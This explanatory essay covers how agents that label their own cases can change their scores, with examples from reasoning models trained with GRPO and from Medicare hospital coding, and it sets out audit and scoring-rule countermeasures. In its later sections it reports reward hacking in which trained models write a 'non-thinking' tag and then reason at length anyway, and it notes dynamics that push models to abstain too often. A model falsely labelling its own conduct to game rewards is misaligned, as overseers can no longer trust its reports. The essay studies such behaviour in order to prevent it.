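# When AI systems classify their own cases to change how they are scored

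## How an agent can change its score by labelling its own case

A self-label is a category that an agent assigns to its own case and that changes the case's score. For example, a language model in training may begin its answer by labelling the problem as hard, and the training program may then allow a longer answer. Similarly, a hospital reports a patient's diagnoses, and Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, uses them to calculate the price of the stay. In both settings, the agent can improve its score either by doing the work better or by reporting a more favourable category.

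An ordinary reward, R(outcome), depends only on the outcome. When the agent labels its own case, the reward also depends on the label it chooses and becomes R(outcome, label). The mislabelling gain is the expected increase in score from choosing the favourable label instead of the true one, if nobody checks.

### A worked example

In this example, an agent handles cases one at a time and labels each one "routine" or "exceptional". It loses 10 points for an error in a case labelled routine, 2 points for an error in a case labelled exceptional, and none for correct work. The agent makes an error in a quarter of its cases, and its current case is actually routine.

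| Label the agent chooses | Cost of an error | Expected penalty at 25% errors | Expected penalty at 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (true) | 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Exceptional (false) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The false label lowers the expected penalty from 2.5 to 0.5 points per case, a saving of 2 points with no change in the work. More generally, an agent with error rate p saves p × (10 − 2) points per case by mislabelling, so the least reliable agents gain most. To save the same 2 points honestly, the agent would have to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, eliminating four errors in five. The false label also weakens the agent's reason to be careful afterwards, because each avoided error now saves 2 points instead of 10.

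### Labels about the case and labels about conduct

The clearest AI examples come from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and often write too much. *PACE* (Feng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 8x + 9 = 23, which a standard language model solves in about 50 tokens (word fragments), while a reasoning model may use more than 1,000. Developers therefore reward short answers, and some use the model's own label for its case to set how strong that reward is.

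Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AdaCtrl*, trained a model to label each case by beginning its response with "[Easy]" or "[Hard]", and rewarded brevity only under "[Easy]". The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) treats training a model to estimate difficulty as an established family of methods. In one of these, SelfBudgeter, the model predicts how many tokens it will need.

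An agent can also label its own conduct, as in "I answered without long reasoning". Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, use a reward that depends on such a label. If a response opens with the marker that closes the thinking section, the training program classifies it as "non-thinking" and gives a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Otherwise it gives 1 and 0. If a model does the same reasoning under either label and is right with probability p, its average reward is 3p − 1 with the non-thinking label and p with the thinking label, so it gains 2p − 1 by mislabelling. That gain is positive only when the model is right more than half the time, so which label is favourable can depend on the case. Models do reason at length under the non-thinking label, which is why Gan and colleagues added a length limit for each question.

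The two sorts of label need different evidence. A label about conduct can be checked against the transcript, which shows whether the long reasoning is there. A label about the case needs evidence from outside the attempt, such as other attempts at the same problem, and even then difficulty is relative to the solver. Huang and colleagues count a problem as easy when the model's own success rate on it passes a threshold, so the true label of a problem can change during training as the model improves.

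### How training reinforces a label

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a task and produces a rollout, which is one complete attempt. A program or a second model gives the rollout a number, called the reward, and an optimiser uses it to adjust the model's parameters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a positive score for an action makes that action more likely in future and a negative score makes it less likely. The model doesn't have to want the reward, or know that it exists, for this to happen.

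Much current training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and all three projects above do. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each rollout against the others. The quantity that drives the update, the advantage, is

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

The routine/exceptional example shows what this does to a label. Suppose a model attempts one routine task eight times, labelling four attempts "routine" and four "exceptional", and makes one error under each label. The six correct rollouts score 0, the "routine" error scores −10 and the "exceptional" error scores −2, so the group average is −1.5. Subtracting that average gives, before the division, +1.5 for each correct rollout, −8.5 for the "routine" error and −0.5 for the "exceptional" error. The "exceptional" rollouts then average +1 and the "routine" ones −1, a gap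 equal to the mislabelling gain of 2. The update therefore pushes the model towards writing "exceptional", even though the work was the same under both labels.

GRPO also assigns the same advantage to every token of a rollout, so the label, a word or two at the start, receives credit for everything that comes after it.

The reward can make the favourable label common only if the model already writes it occasionally, by chance or from earlier training. If all eight rollouts in a group carry the same label, the label creates no difference in their scores, so training doesn't reinforce one label over another.

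Dividing by the standard deviation also affects the pressure to mislabel. Suppose all eight attempts fail, with four scoring −10 and four scoring −2. The advantages are −1 and +1, and they stay the same if the designer narrows the penalties to 10 and 9. On tasks where the attempts would otherwise score alike, shrinking the difference between categories may therefore reduce the pressure much less than it reduces the mislabelling gain. The textbook describes a proposal to drop the division for a related reason, which is that dividing gives extra weight to questions on which nearly every attempt succeeds or nearly every attempt fails.

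### Why designers sort cases at all

Even if labels create this incentive, designers hesitate to remove them because some cases are harder than others. If every bad outcome carries the same penalty, a surgeon who accepts frail patients collects more penalties than an equally good surgeon who turns them away, so it makes sense for surgeons to refuse frail patients.

Feng and colleagues applied a uniform length penalty during training and tracked the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Problems the model solved more than 75% of the time counted as simple, and the rest counted as hard. Accuracy stayed high on the simple problems but dropped sharply on the hard ones, because the penalty had cut reasoning that the hard problems needed.

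*The Halt Vector* (2026) measures the mismatch on 3,000 stored problems with eight attempts each. Correct answers took about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones. A single length limit left roughly 52% of the problems without a useful training signal, against about 1% when each problem had a limit derived from its own correct answers. That calculation involved no training. When the same project trained a model on AMC competition problems, a single global penalty beat every per-problem budget, though it shortened the reasoning by only 5.9% and accuracy fell from 0.813 to 0.803. The case for sorting is therefore plausible but only partly supported by measurement.

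Even when scoring requires categories, the agent need not choose them. Feng and colleagues compute difficulty from the share of rollouts that succeed, and *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses the same measure to relax its length penalty. Where no such measure is available, as has mostly been true in health care, self-labels are attractive because the agent is already looking at the case.

### How Medicare pays by category

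In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals and doctors directly for the services they provide. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private plans a monthly sum per member, and the plans pay for the care.

Traditional Medicare pays for a hospital stay at a price fixed in advance. It sorts each stay into a payment group (officially a diagnosis-related group, or DRG) and multiplies a base rate by that group's weight, which reflects how costly such patients usually are. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives the fiscal 2026 base rate for operating costs as $6,753 before adjustments in the November 2025 revision of its guide *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024). The guide lists 346 basic groups, most of which are split into two or three according to whether the hospital recorded a complication or accompanying illness and how serious it was, making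 772 groups in all. If two neighbouring groups had invented weights of 1.0 and 1.5, recording one more diagnosis would raise the operating payment from $6,753 to about $10,130.

Hospitals report a principal diagnosis, up to 24 secondary diagnoses, and the procedures they performed, so a payment group combines labels about the case with labels about the hospital's conduct. Medicare also cuts base payments by up to 3% for excess readmissions, and it generally cuts payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals that do worst on preventable conditions such as falls and surgical infections.

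Medicare Advantage uses a risk score calculated mainly from a person's age, sex and reported diagnoses. MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2024, revised November 2025) describes the core of the payment formula as a monthly base rate multiplied by that score. The programme covered 55% of eligible people in 2025 and cost $494 billion in 2024. As in the surgeon's case, the adjustment exists because plans would otherwise do best by enrolling healthy people.

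*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the example of a hypothetical Mr. Smith, who is 73 and has diabetes and heart failure. His plan receives $12,000 a year for an average member. With the diagnoses that doctors in traditional Medicare would typically record, his risk score is 0.912 and the plan receives $10,943 for him. If the plan searches his records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, his score rises to 1.076 and the payment rises by 18%, to $12,911.

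The example depends on Mr. Smith's extra diagnosis being true. Upcoding means reporting a diagnosis or billing category that brings a higher payment or a lighter penalty than the case warrants. Coding intensity is a broader term for the number and severity of diagnoses recorded for equally healthy patients. Doctors in traditional Medicare need to record only the diagnoses that support the services they bill for, so their records omit conditions that patients really have. A plan can therefore raise its coding intensity without reporting anything false, and KFF notes that higher intensity is not necessarily fraudulent. True and false labels are harder to separate in a medical record than in the worked example.

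### How far the comparison holds

Models are comparable to hospitals here because in both cases the scored party holds the information and picks the label. Medicare does not examine the patient. It sees codes and the record behind them, which the hospital or the plan's own doctors wrote. That record may also be open to influence. In January 2026, affiliates of the health care group Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle US government claims that they had pressed doctors to add diagnoses to records after visits, often months later. The Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* states that the claims are only allegations and that there has been no finding of liability. A model likewise writes both its label and the reasoning that seems to justify it.

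Intent is one place where the comparison may fail. A hospital manager can understand the payment rules and decide to exploit them, whereas the arithmetic of the eight rollouts can push a model toward similar behavior without the model deciding anything. Professional conscience may also restrain hospitals where nothing equivalent restrains a model. Hospitals can anticipate penalties too, so news of a large settlement may change the coding of a hospital that has never been audited. Training updates respond to the rewards the program actually assigned, so a threatened penalty has no effect through those updates unless it is applied to a rollout, though a model that reads about audits in its instructions might still react to them.

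Checking a model's labels is much easier in training. GRPO already produces several attempts at each task, and *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) points out that this makes it practical to estimate difficulty during training. Huang and colleagues sampled 16 responses per problem and compared every difficulty tag with the resulting success rate. A hospital auditor can't repeat a patient's case to check its label in this way. The advantage is limited to tasks with answers that a program can verify, and it mostly disappears once the model is in use, because the model then handles each case only once.

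The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money. The U.S. Code (2010) defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, and requires no proof of a specific intent to defraud. But the definition applies only to persons. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, observes that the law imposes duties on persons and that AI agents are not persons, so at present they have no laws to follow. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) see this gap as a strain on legal doctrines built around a guilty mind. The gap is widest for a model in training, whose false labels exploit only a reward function. When an insurer uses an AI tool to search records for diagnoses, the insurer submits the diagnoses and remains responsible for them.

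Designers and regulators have three main countermeasures. Audit sampling checks a fraction of self-labels against better evidence and corrects or punishes the false ones. Under external classification, a person or system other than the scored agent assigns the category. A category-independent penalty deducts the same number of points for an error, say 5, whatever label the agent chose. This removes the gain from mislabelling but penalizes errors on hard and easy cases equally.

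## When theory predicts truthful labels

An audit can deter mislabelling by putting the gain at risk. Whether it does depends on the gain g, the share p of labels that the auditor checks, the chance d that a check exposes a false label, and the fine F that an exposed agent incurs in addition to getting its true score back.

### The audit condition

An agent that mislabels a case gains g straight away. With probability p × d the auditor checks the label and finds it false, and the agent then gives back g and pays F. The false label is therefore worth g − p·d·(g + F) on average, and truth pays at least as well when

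p · d · (g + F) ≥ g.

In the routine/exceptional example, g was 2 points. Suppose a check catches 80% of false labels and the fine is 6 points. A caught agent loses the 2-point gain plus the fine, or 8 points, so each check on a false label lowers its score by 6.4 points on average. The auditor must therefore check at least 2 ÷ 6.4, or about 31%, of the "exceptional" labels.

If F is zero, a caught agent only has its score corrected to what a truthful label would have earned, so it never loses by labeling falsely. The condition becomes p × d ≥ 1, which no audit rate can meet when checks miss a fifth of false labels. Even if the auditor checks every label, the agent gains an average of 0.4 points per false label.

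The audit rate needed to deter mislabelling also depends on how often the agent makes errors. An agent that errs in 5% of its cases gains only 0.4 points by mislabelling, and a rate of 8% deters it, while one that errs in half its cases gains 4 points and takes a rate of 50% to deter. An audit rate chosen for the average agent therefore doesn't deter the least reliable agents, whose labels matter most.

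### Honest labels that fail the check

Auditors also reject some true labels. Let p be the audit rate, e the chance that a check wrongly rejects an honest "exceptional" label, g the label's value to an agent whose case really is exceptional, and F the fine. The agent then expects to lose p·e·(g + F) by labeling the case honestly. With a 31% audit rate, a 10% chance of wrongful rejection, a label worth 2 points and a 6-point fine, the expected loss is about a quarter of a point per case, or an eighth of the label's value.

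When the auditor checks no more than the condition requires, the average loss to honest agents simplifies to g × e ÷ d, which doesn't depend on the audit rate or the fine. Checking fewer labels and fining more heavily therefore leaves the average loss unchanged but concentrates it on fewer honest agents.

Checking more than necessary can lead agents to label hard cases "routine". If the auditor checks every label and fines 6 points, this happens once e passes 25%, because agents with hard cases then do better with a false "routine" label than an honest "exceptional" one. Wrongful fines on honest "routine" labels also weaken deterrence, because they make the true label less attractive to an agent with a routine case. If the auditor checks both labels at the same rate and wrongly fines 10% of the honest "routine" labels it checks, the required checking rate rises from 31% to about 34%.

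### Trading checks for larger fines

Checking rarely and fining heavily can save money, since checks cost money and fines mostly don't. With g = 2 and d = 0.8, the smallest fine that makes truthful labeling the better choice is as follows.

| Share of labels checked | Smallest sufficient fine (points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 |
| 31% | 6 |
| 10% | 23 |
| 5% | 48 |
| 1% | 248 |

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, took this reasoning to its limit. He added up what crime costs society: the net damage from offences, the expense of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of the punishments. If offenders respond only to the product of the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment, halving the chance and doubling the punishment doesn't change the number of offences, the damage or the total punishment, but it reduces the cost of police and courts.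 The cheapest policy is therefore a chance of conviction close to zero and a very severe punishment.

Becker doubted that this would hold everywhere. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh, which raises the cost of each conviction. Becker noted that eighteenth- and nineteenth-century English law prescribed death for many lesser crimes, but the courts seldom carried it out. People with judicial experience also commonly thought that offenders respond more to changes in the chance of conviction than to changes in the punishment. In Becker's model, this means that offenders like risk, and the best policy then combines a moderate chance of conviction with a moderate punishment. Society may also object to punishing a few offenders enormously while most go free.

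False flags strengthen that last objection. At a 1% audit rate with a 248-point fine and e at 10%, an honest "exceptional" label loses a quarter of a point on average, but one in a thousand loses 250 points. Duncan and Nolan (2017), in *Disputes, Debt and Equity*, studied a lender and a risk-averse entrepreneur who may end up disputing the entrepreneur's revenue reports. They found that the prospect of disputes favoured contracts with limited penalties and no random monitoring, even when the lender could commit to monitoring at random. Heavy, rare fines therefore look best where checks seldom err and the agent doesn't mind risk. Becker's limiting case fits hospitals poorly because they can appeal and go bankrupt.

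### Which labels to check

An auditor can choose which favourable labels to check, whereas the audit condition treats them all alike. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, analysed two parties who share risk when one has an income that the other can learn only through a costly check. Without a check, the payment between them must be a fixed amount, because the informed party would otherwise claim whichever income made the payment smallest. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract that uses no randomness sets a fixed payment and checks only when the informed party reports an income below some threshold. Such a contract resembles a bond, where creditors examine the firm's books only if it defaults, or an insurance policy with a deductible.

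For self-labels, this means checking only the claims that would lead to lenient treatment. A system gains nothing by labeling an exceptional case "routine", so checks on "routine" labels would find little besides honest mistakes.

Townsend then showed that checking low reports at random can do better than checking all of them. Suppose the auditor checks every low report and a liar would lose everything. Someone who truthfully reports a high income keeps something, so the threat is stronger than it needs to be. The auditor can skip a few checks to save money and still leave no reason to lie. Townsend called this a major criticism of the non-random scheme. Both results assume that a check always reveals the truth (d = 1 and e = 0).

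In the routine/exceptional example, the auditor can limit checks further because the label changes the score only when the agent makes an error. Suppose the auditor can see errors without a check and examines only the "exceptional" labels attached to them. A false label there saves the agent 8 points, and being caught loses it 14. The auditor must check 71% of these labels, which is 18% of all "exceptional" labels if a quarter of the cases contain errors, well below 31%. The 71% applies whatever the agent's error rate, so the auditor no longer needs to know how reliable each agent is.

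Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, asked how someone collecting a payment should audit people whose wealth is hidden. In the efficient schemes, richer people pay more before any audit and are less likely to be audited. The collector audits at random and pays rebates afterwards. Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, restate the model in a way that makes the rebates easier to understand. A rebate paid without an audit also attracts people who understate their wealth, whereas a rebate paid after an audit goes only to those who told the truth. The collector should therefore offer unaudited rebates only once the audited ones have reached their maximum. Kattwinkel and Preusser also show that an efficient scheme can avoid random audits only if the collector's revenue matches a debt contract, where the collector audits every payment below a threshold and none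 above it.

Rebates can considerably reduce the number of checks needed. Suppose the "exceptional" label brings no relief by itself, but an agent receives a 20-point bonus when an auditor checks the label and confirms it. At a 10% audit rate, an agent with a truly exceptional case gains 2 points on average, ignoring wrongful rejections. A false label passes a fifth of its checks, so it gains 0.4 points on average from the bonus but loses 0.48 to the 6-point fine. Auditing 10% of labels, rather than 31%, is therefore enough to make truthful labeling the better choice. The disadvantage is that most honest agents receive nothing, while a few receive the full bonus.

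An auditor with a fixed budget may have to change the scores as well. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study a principal who divides a good among several agents and can audit only some of them. The best mechanism combines targeted random audits with allocations that depart from the ideal. The equivalent for self-labels is to shrink the difference in penalties between categories. With a 10% audit rate, a 6-point fine and no bonus, raising the penalty for an "exceptional" error from 2 points to 8 reduces the gain from mislabelling to 0.5, just below the expected loss of 0.52. Labels become truthful, but exceptional cases lose three quarters of the leniency the category was meant to provide.

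### Audits of hospital payment groups

Two models apply this reasoning directly to upcoding. Naegelen and Mougeot examine payment systems that split each diagnosis group by severity. They find that without audits, no scheme that gives severe patients more intensive treatment than mild ones can deter upcoding. With audits, splitting can work if mild patients make up a large enough share. The result without audits matters more here, because it means better prices cannot replace audits when the payer also wants severe patients to receive more care.

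Kuhn and Siciliani, in *Upcoding and Optimal Auditing in Health Care* (2008), model a provider that can attract more patients by raising quality and can also inflate its reported activity, which is called upcoding. They compare a purchaser who can commit to an audit policy in advance with one who can't. If the price is set externally and quality and upcoding contribute additively to reported output, the purchaser who can commit audits more often. One intuitive reason is that audits that deter upcoding find nothing, so a purchaser free to reconsider would skip them to save money, and providers would expect that.

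A developer can commit to an audit rate more easily than a public insurer can. Once the rate is in the training code, the program will keep checking labels even after the model has stopped mislabelling. The developer can still be tempted to lower the rate between training runs, but a low count of false labels is a weak reason to do so if the audits are keeping the count low.

### When some false labels are impossible

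So far the agent could attach either label to any case, but the evidence often rules some labels out. A hospital can more easily describe mild pneumonia as severe than as a heart transplant. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies agents whose possible reports depend on the truth in this way.

Green and Laffont characterised the restrictions on reports under which the revelation principle still holds. Under this principle, a standard result in economic theory, any result that a scheme achieves can also be achieved by a scheme in which telling the truth is optimal. A designer looking for the best scheme therefore only has to consider truthful ones. Green and Laffont's "nested range condition" requires, roughly, that if a case of type A can pass as B, and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C.

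Sometimes a scheme can score every case correctly only if some agents use false labels. Suppose cases are routine, complicated or exceptional, and the evidence lets an agent overstate a case by only one step. The designer wants leniency only for complicated and exceptional cases. A truthful scheme would have to give leniency to the "complicated" label, but then agents with routine cases would claim it too. If the designer reserves leniency for the "exceptional" label instead, agents with complicated cases will overstate them and get the intended score, while agents with routine cases can't claim that label.

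This scheme would fail an audit that counts false labels but pass one that compares scores with true categories. The labels would still mislead anyone who used them for something else, such as hospital statistics or decisions about which problems a model should train on. In *Implementation with Partial Verification*, Singh and Wittman (2001) argued that Green and Laffont's condition may be too restrictive, so they also considered schemes that work without truthful reports.

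Real evidence usually makes a false label harder to sustain without making it impossible. *Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) models this with tests that an agent passes with a probability set by its true type. This probability plays the role of the detection rate d. As the tests improve, the designer's best scheme moves continuously from the best it could do without verification to taking the agent's whole surplus. Checks therefore have some value even when they fall well short of proof. This fits the audit condition, where more checks or a larger fine can offset a lower d, as long as there is a fine.

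### Why large fines weaken in group-normalised training

In the audit condition, doubling the fine doubles a mislabelling agent's expected penalty. This proportionality no longer holds when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The calculations below are an original derivation from the GRPO formula, not a published result.

Take G rollouts that would all receive the same score, and fine one of them F points. The group average falls by F ÷ G, so the fined rollout lies F(G − 1) ÷ G below it. The standard deviation of the group is F√(G − 1) ÷ G. Dividing the first by the second gives

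advantage of the fined rollout = −√(G − 1).

The size of the fine cancels out, so with 16 rollouts the fined rollout's advantage is about −3.9 whether the fine is 6 points or 6,000. Each of the other 15 receives about +0.26.

This undermines the trade-off between audit rate and fine size in the table of fines. A designer who reduces the audit rate from 5% to 1% needs each fine to count about five times as much, but fines in such a group already count for as much as they can.

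The same division applies to the gain from mislabelling, and it raises the audit rate needed to discourage false labels. Suppose 16 attempts at a routine case are equally good, but one carries a false "exceptional" label that earns 2 extra points. Its advantage is +3.9 if the auditor misses the label and −3.9 if the auditor catches and fines it. These advantages are equal in size, so training discourages the false label only if the auditor catches it more than half the time. If checks detect 80% of false labels, the audit rate must exceed 62.5%, twice the 31% that the audit condition gave for a 6-point fine.

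The threshold is lower when false labels are common. If eight of the 16 attempts have false labels, even an unlimited fine makes truthful labelling the better choice on average only if the audit rate is at least about 20%. An audit rate between 20% and 62.5% could therefore reduce mislabelling while it is widespread but reinforce it once it is rare. Training at such a rate would probably leave some false labels.

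These figures describe the extreme case, in which the attempts differ only in their labels. Where some attempts fail and lose 10 points, the scores already vary, so a larger fine has more effect until it dominates that variation. Removing the division, as the proposal in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* would, restores the original condition. A rare 248-point fine would then cause a rare, very large update, which is awkward to train on. For developers who keep the division, frequent checks with moderate fines are safer.

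### Scores that make the label truthful without an audit

The false "exceptional" label is attractive because it reduces the penalty and the agent gives up nothing to use it. A designer can change this by deducting points for the label. Suppose "routine" carries a penalty of 10 points per error, while "exceptional" carries a penalty of 2 points per error plus 2 points deducted in advance. An agent with error rate q expects to lose 10q under "routine" and 2q + 2 under "exceptional", so "exceptional" is better only if q is above 25%. The agent's choice therefore reveals whether its error rate is above 25%, without anyone having to check the label.

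The same idea underlies a scoring rule for language models that may answer "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and then scoring it as follows: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake. A model that is right with probability c expects

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

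from answering, and this is positive exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3, which is the value that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses.) At t = 0 mistakes cost nothing, as in ordinary right-or-wrong grading, and a model loses nothing by guessing.

"I don't know" is also a self-label, but unlike the "exceptional" label, which has no penalty, it can lower a model's score. A model that knows the answer gives up almost a full point by claiming ignorance, while a model that is guessing avoids an expected loss.

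Other scoring rules create the same kind of threshold. *I-CALM* (2026) tells models that they will get 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a mistake, so answering has the higher expected score when confidence is above 70%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* rewrites the 75% rule without negative numbers, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a mistake. The incentive is identical because these are the original scores of 1, 0 and −3 with 3 added and the result divided by 4, but a model given the rule in words may respond differently to the two versions.

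It also matters whether the model is told the scoring rule. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) states the required confidence in every prompt and varies only that number and the question. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) evaluates products that look up documents before answering. It deducts 4 points for a mistake, so answering improves the expected score only above 80% confidence, but it does not tell the products this. It therefore measures the caution that their makers built in. Kalai and colleagues argue for stating the threshold, because a single model can then be best at every threshold, whereas hidden thresholds force a trade-off between cautious and bold models. They propose this as a way to evaluate models and leave open whether existing models adjust their answers to the stated threshold.

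Such a menu reveals only the agent's confidence, not whether the case itself was unusual. In the priced version of the routine/exceptional example, an unreliable agent will label an ordinary case "exceptional", and that label will be correct under the rule. For the menu to work, the agent's confidence must also track its real chance of success. A model that is 90% confident but right half the time will answer when it shouldn't.

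### What the abstention menu does under GRPO

Using the menu as a training reward brings back the problem with normalisation. Under the GRPO formula, if 15 of 16 rollouts abstain and one answers, the answer's advantage is +3.9 if it is correct and −3.9 if it is wrong, whatever penalty the designer chose. Training then encourages answering when the model is right more than half the time, regardless of the threshold t.

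If t is 0.75 and the model is right 60% of the time, the menu favours abstaining but the update favours the rare answer. If t is 0.25 and the model is right 40% of the time, the menu favours answering but the update pushes towards "I don't know", which is one way a model can come to abstain too often. The distortion is largest when nearly all the rollouts make the same choice.

A model can also abstain too often because its rollouts no longer include any answers to learn from. Suppose t = 0.75 and the model gets a question right half the time. In a group of eight answers and eight abstentions, four answers score 1, four score −3, and the abstentions score 0. Answers average −1, so the update favours abstaining, as it should at that level of skill. After repeated updates, all 16 rollouts may abstain. Every score is then 0, so the question produces no update. Training on other questions may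 later raise the model's accuracy on this one to 90%, but this question can't produce an update towards answering until the model happens to answer it again.

A designer could require the model to attempt some cases during training, however it labels them. *I-CALM* shows a simple way to get these attempts, which is to prompt a model that has said "I don't know" to give its best guess anyway and state its confidence. Comparing those guesses with the correct answers shows how often the model abstained on questions it could have answered. But if the guess affected the score, the model would have a reason to adjust the guess too.

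### A simulation of hospitals that respond to audits

Deterrence can shift an agent's effort to something other than honest work. In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a simulated hospital to look for this. Each patient has a true clinical group, and a coder picks the group that determines the payment. Care teams also decide which patients to accept or delay and how much effort to spend on each.

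The coder's rule is a version of the audit condition. For each group the coder could choose, it starts with the extra payment, weighted by how much the hospital cares about money, and subtracts two amounts. The first is the chance of an audit times a penalty proportional to the extra payment. The second is for ethical discomfort, which grows with the exaggeration. Since the gain and the penalty are both proportional to the extra payment, a higher-paying false code is less tempting only if it is more likely to be audited or causes more discomfort.

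The upcoding rate was 0.226 when the hospital put a strong weight on profit and a weak one on quality, and 0.027 when the weights were reversed. Wang and colleagues then varied the audit probability between 0 and 0.5 while holding the other settings fixed. In a hospital that weighted profit and quality equally, more auditing reduced the upcoding rate from 0.636 to 0.001, but it also more than doubled the hospital's tendency to favour easy patients over complicated ones.

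The fall in upcoding is expected, since the penalty for it is part of the coder's rule. The shift towards easy patients is more informative because it appeared in a different decision, about which patients to accept. Once audits stop a hospital from recovering the cost of a difficult patient through a better-paid code, it has less reason to accept that patient, much like the surgeon who turns away frail patients. The size of the effect means little outside the simulation, because Wang and colleagues did not calibrate it to any real hospital and its care teams follow fixed formulas instead of working out their best response.

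In a further experiment, a language model edited the rules as computer code, and the researchers kept the versions that scored best. When the objective combined the hospital's funds with its reputation and penalised unsafe behaviour, the selected program had no upcoding, while a profit-seeking program had a rate of 0.758. The selected program also cut the share of patients rejected from 6.8% to 3.3% and kept about 75% of the funds.

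This is much weaker evidence for a payment rule than it first appears, because the search could edit parts of the coder's own decision rule. The selected program subtracts 100 from the score of any code that departs from the truth by more than a set margin, and Wang and colleagues credit that penalty with bringing upcoding to exactly zero. The best of the starting programs also had no upcoding, and the audit schedule never changed. A public insurer cannot build such a prohibition into how a hospital's coders make decisions. A developer can train the model that writes the labels, but penalizing departures from the truth requires knowing the true category.

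## Training experiments in which a model's own tag sets its reward

A hybrid reasoning model can reason at length before giving its solution (thinking mode) or give it directly (non-thinking mode). Some of these models choose the mode themselves, and the opening of the response serves as the tag. Because short answers take less compute, several research groups have trained models with a higher reward for correct answers under the non-thinking tag. A model can get the higher reward by answering briefly, or by writing the non-thinking tag and then reasoning at length anyway.

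### When the false tag pays

Gan and colleagues started from the reward in *Learning When to Think* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), whose method is called AutoThink. An answer tagged as non-thinking scores 2 if right and −1 if wrong, while one tagged as thinking scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If a model reasons under either tag and is right more than half the time, it scores higher on average by falsely tagging its answers as non-thinking. At 80% accuracy, the non-thinking tag averages 1.4 points and the thinking tag averages 0.8.

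If the model is right 80% of the time after long reasoning and 50% of the time without it, a short answer earns 0.5 on average and open thinking earns 0.8, so an honest model should think openly. Long reasoning under the false tag earns 1.4. If p is the accuracy after long reasoning, a short answer earns more than open thinking only when its own accuracy is above (1 + p) ÷ 3, which is 60% here. On easy problems, short answers are well above this threshold, and hidden reasoning adds little. On problems the model usually gets wrong even after long reasoning, the −1 makes the false tag earn less than open thinking. The incentive to use the false tag is strongest in between, where the model succeeds if it reasons and often fails if it doesn't.

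### What happened under AutoThink

Tu and colleagues worked mainly with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, an open reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters that normally thinks before every answer. They found that an ellipsis at the start of the thinking section makes the model skip thinking on only some attempts. Before training, the share of non-thinking answers was roughly the same across eight difficulty levels of MATH500 problems. The first of three training stages kept both tags in use, the second applied the plain reward, and the third added a reward that depended on length.

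Gan and colleagues tested the resulting models on AIME24, the 30 problems from a difficult American school mathematics contest in 2024. After the first stage, responses averaged 10,845 tokens under the non-thinking tag and 11,976 under the thinking tag. Gan and colleagues reproduce one response in which the model closes the thinking section immediately, continues with "Wait" and "Alternatively", closes the section again and gives the correct answer.

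AIME24 is the extreme case. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the same model averaged 5,876 tokens under the non-thinking tag and 9,712 under the thinking tag, so the tag still partly predicted length.

The incentive doesn't neatly explain the AIME24 result. The model solved only 27.1% of those problems, and at that accuracy the false tag loses about 0.46 points per response. The tag appeared on 22.8% of responses, so the model may have used it mostly on the problems it could usually solve. Or the model may have learned the habit on easier training problems, where the tag raised its reward, and carried it over. Optimisers reinforce habits across many problems at once, so a false tag can appear even where it lowers the model's score.

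Tu and colleagues ran a test that bears on mislabelling, though they did not design it to detect this. They forced the model's tag and measured its responses. Before training, instructing the model to skip thinking cut its AIME24 responses by two thirds, from 17,322 tokens to 5,793, and its accuracy fell from 27.5% to 15.8%. After all three stages of training, forcing the non-thinking tag cut responses by only an eighth, from 9,862 tokens to 8,668, and accuracy fell from 35.0% to 32.7%. Responses of that length are too long to be direct answers, though the before-and-after comparison is approximate because the two forcing prompts were worded differently.

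On easier material, the tag kept more of its meaning. On the MATH benchmark, the trained model was right 90.1% of the time when it chose not to think and 56.4% of the time when it chose to think. It used an average of 1,592 tokens without thinking and 5,090 with thinking. It evidently used the non-thinking mode for the easier problems. Tu and colleagues list reward hacking, in which the model reasons after the thinking section ends, as a limitation of their method.

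### Attempts to keep the tag honest

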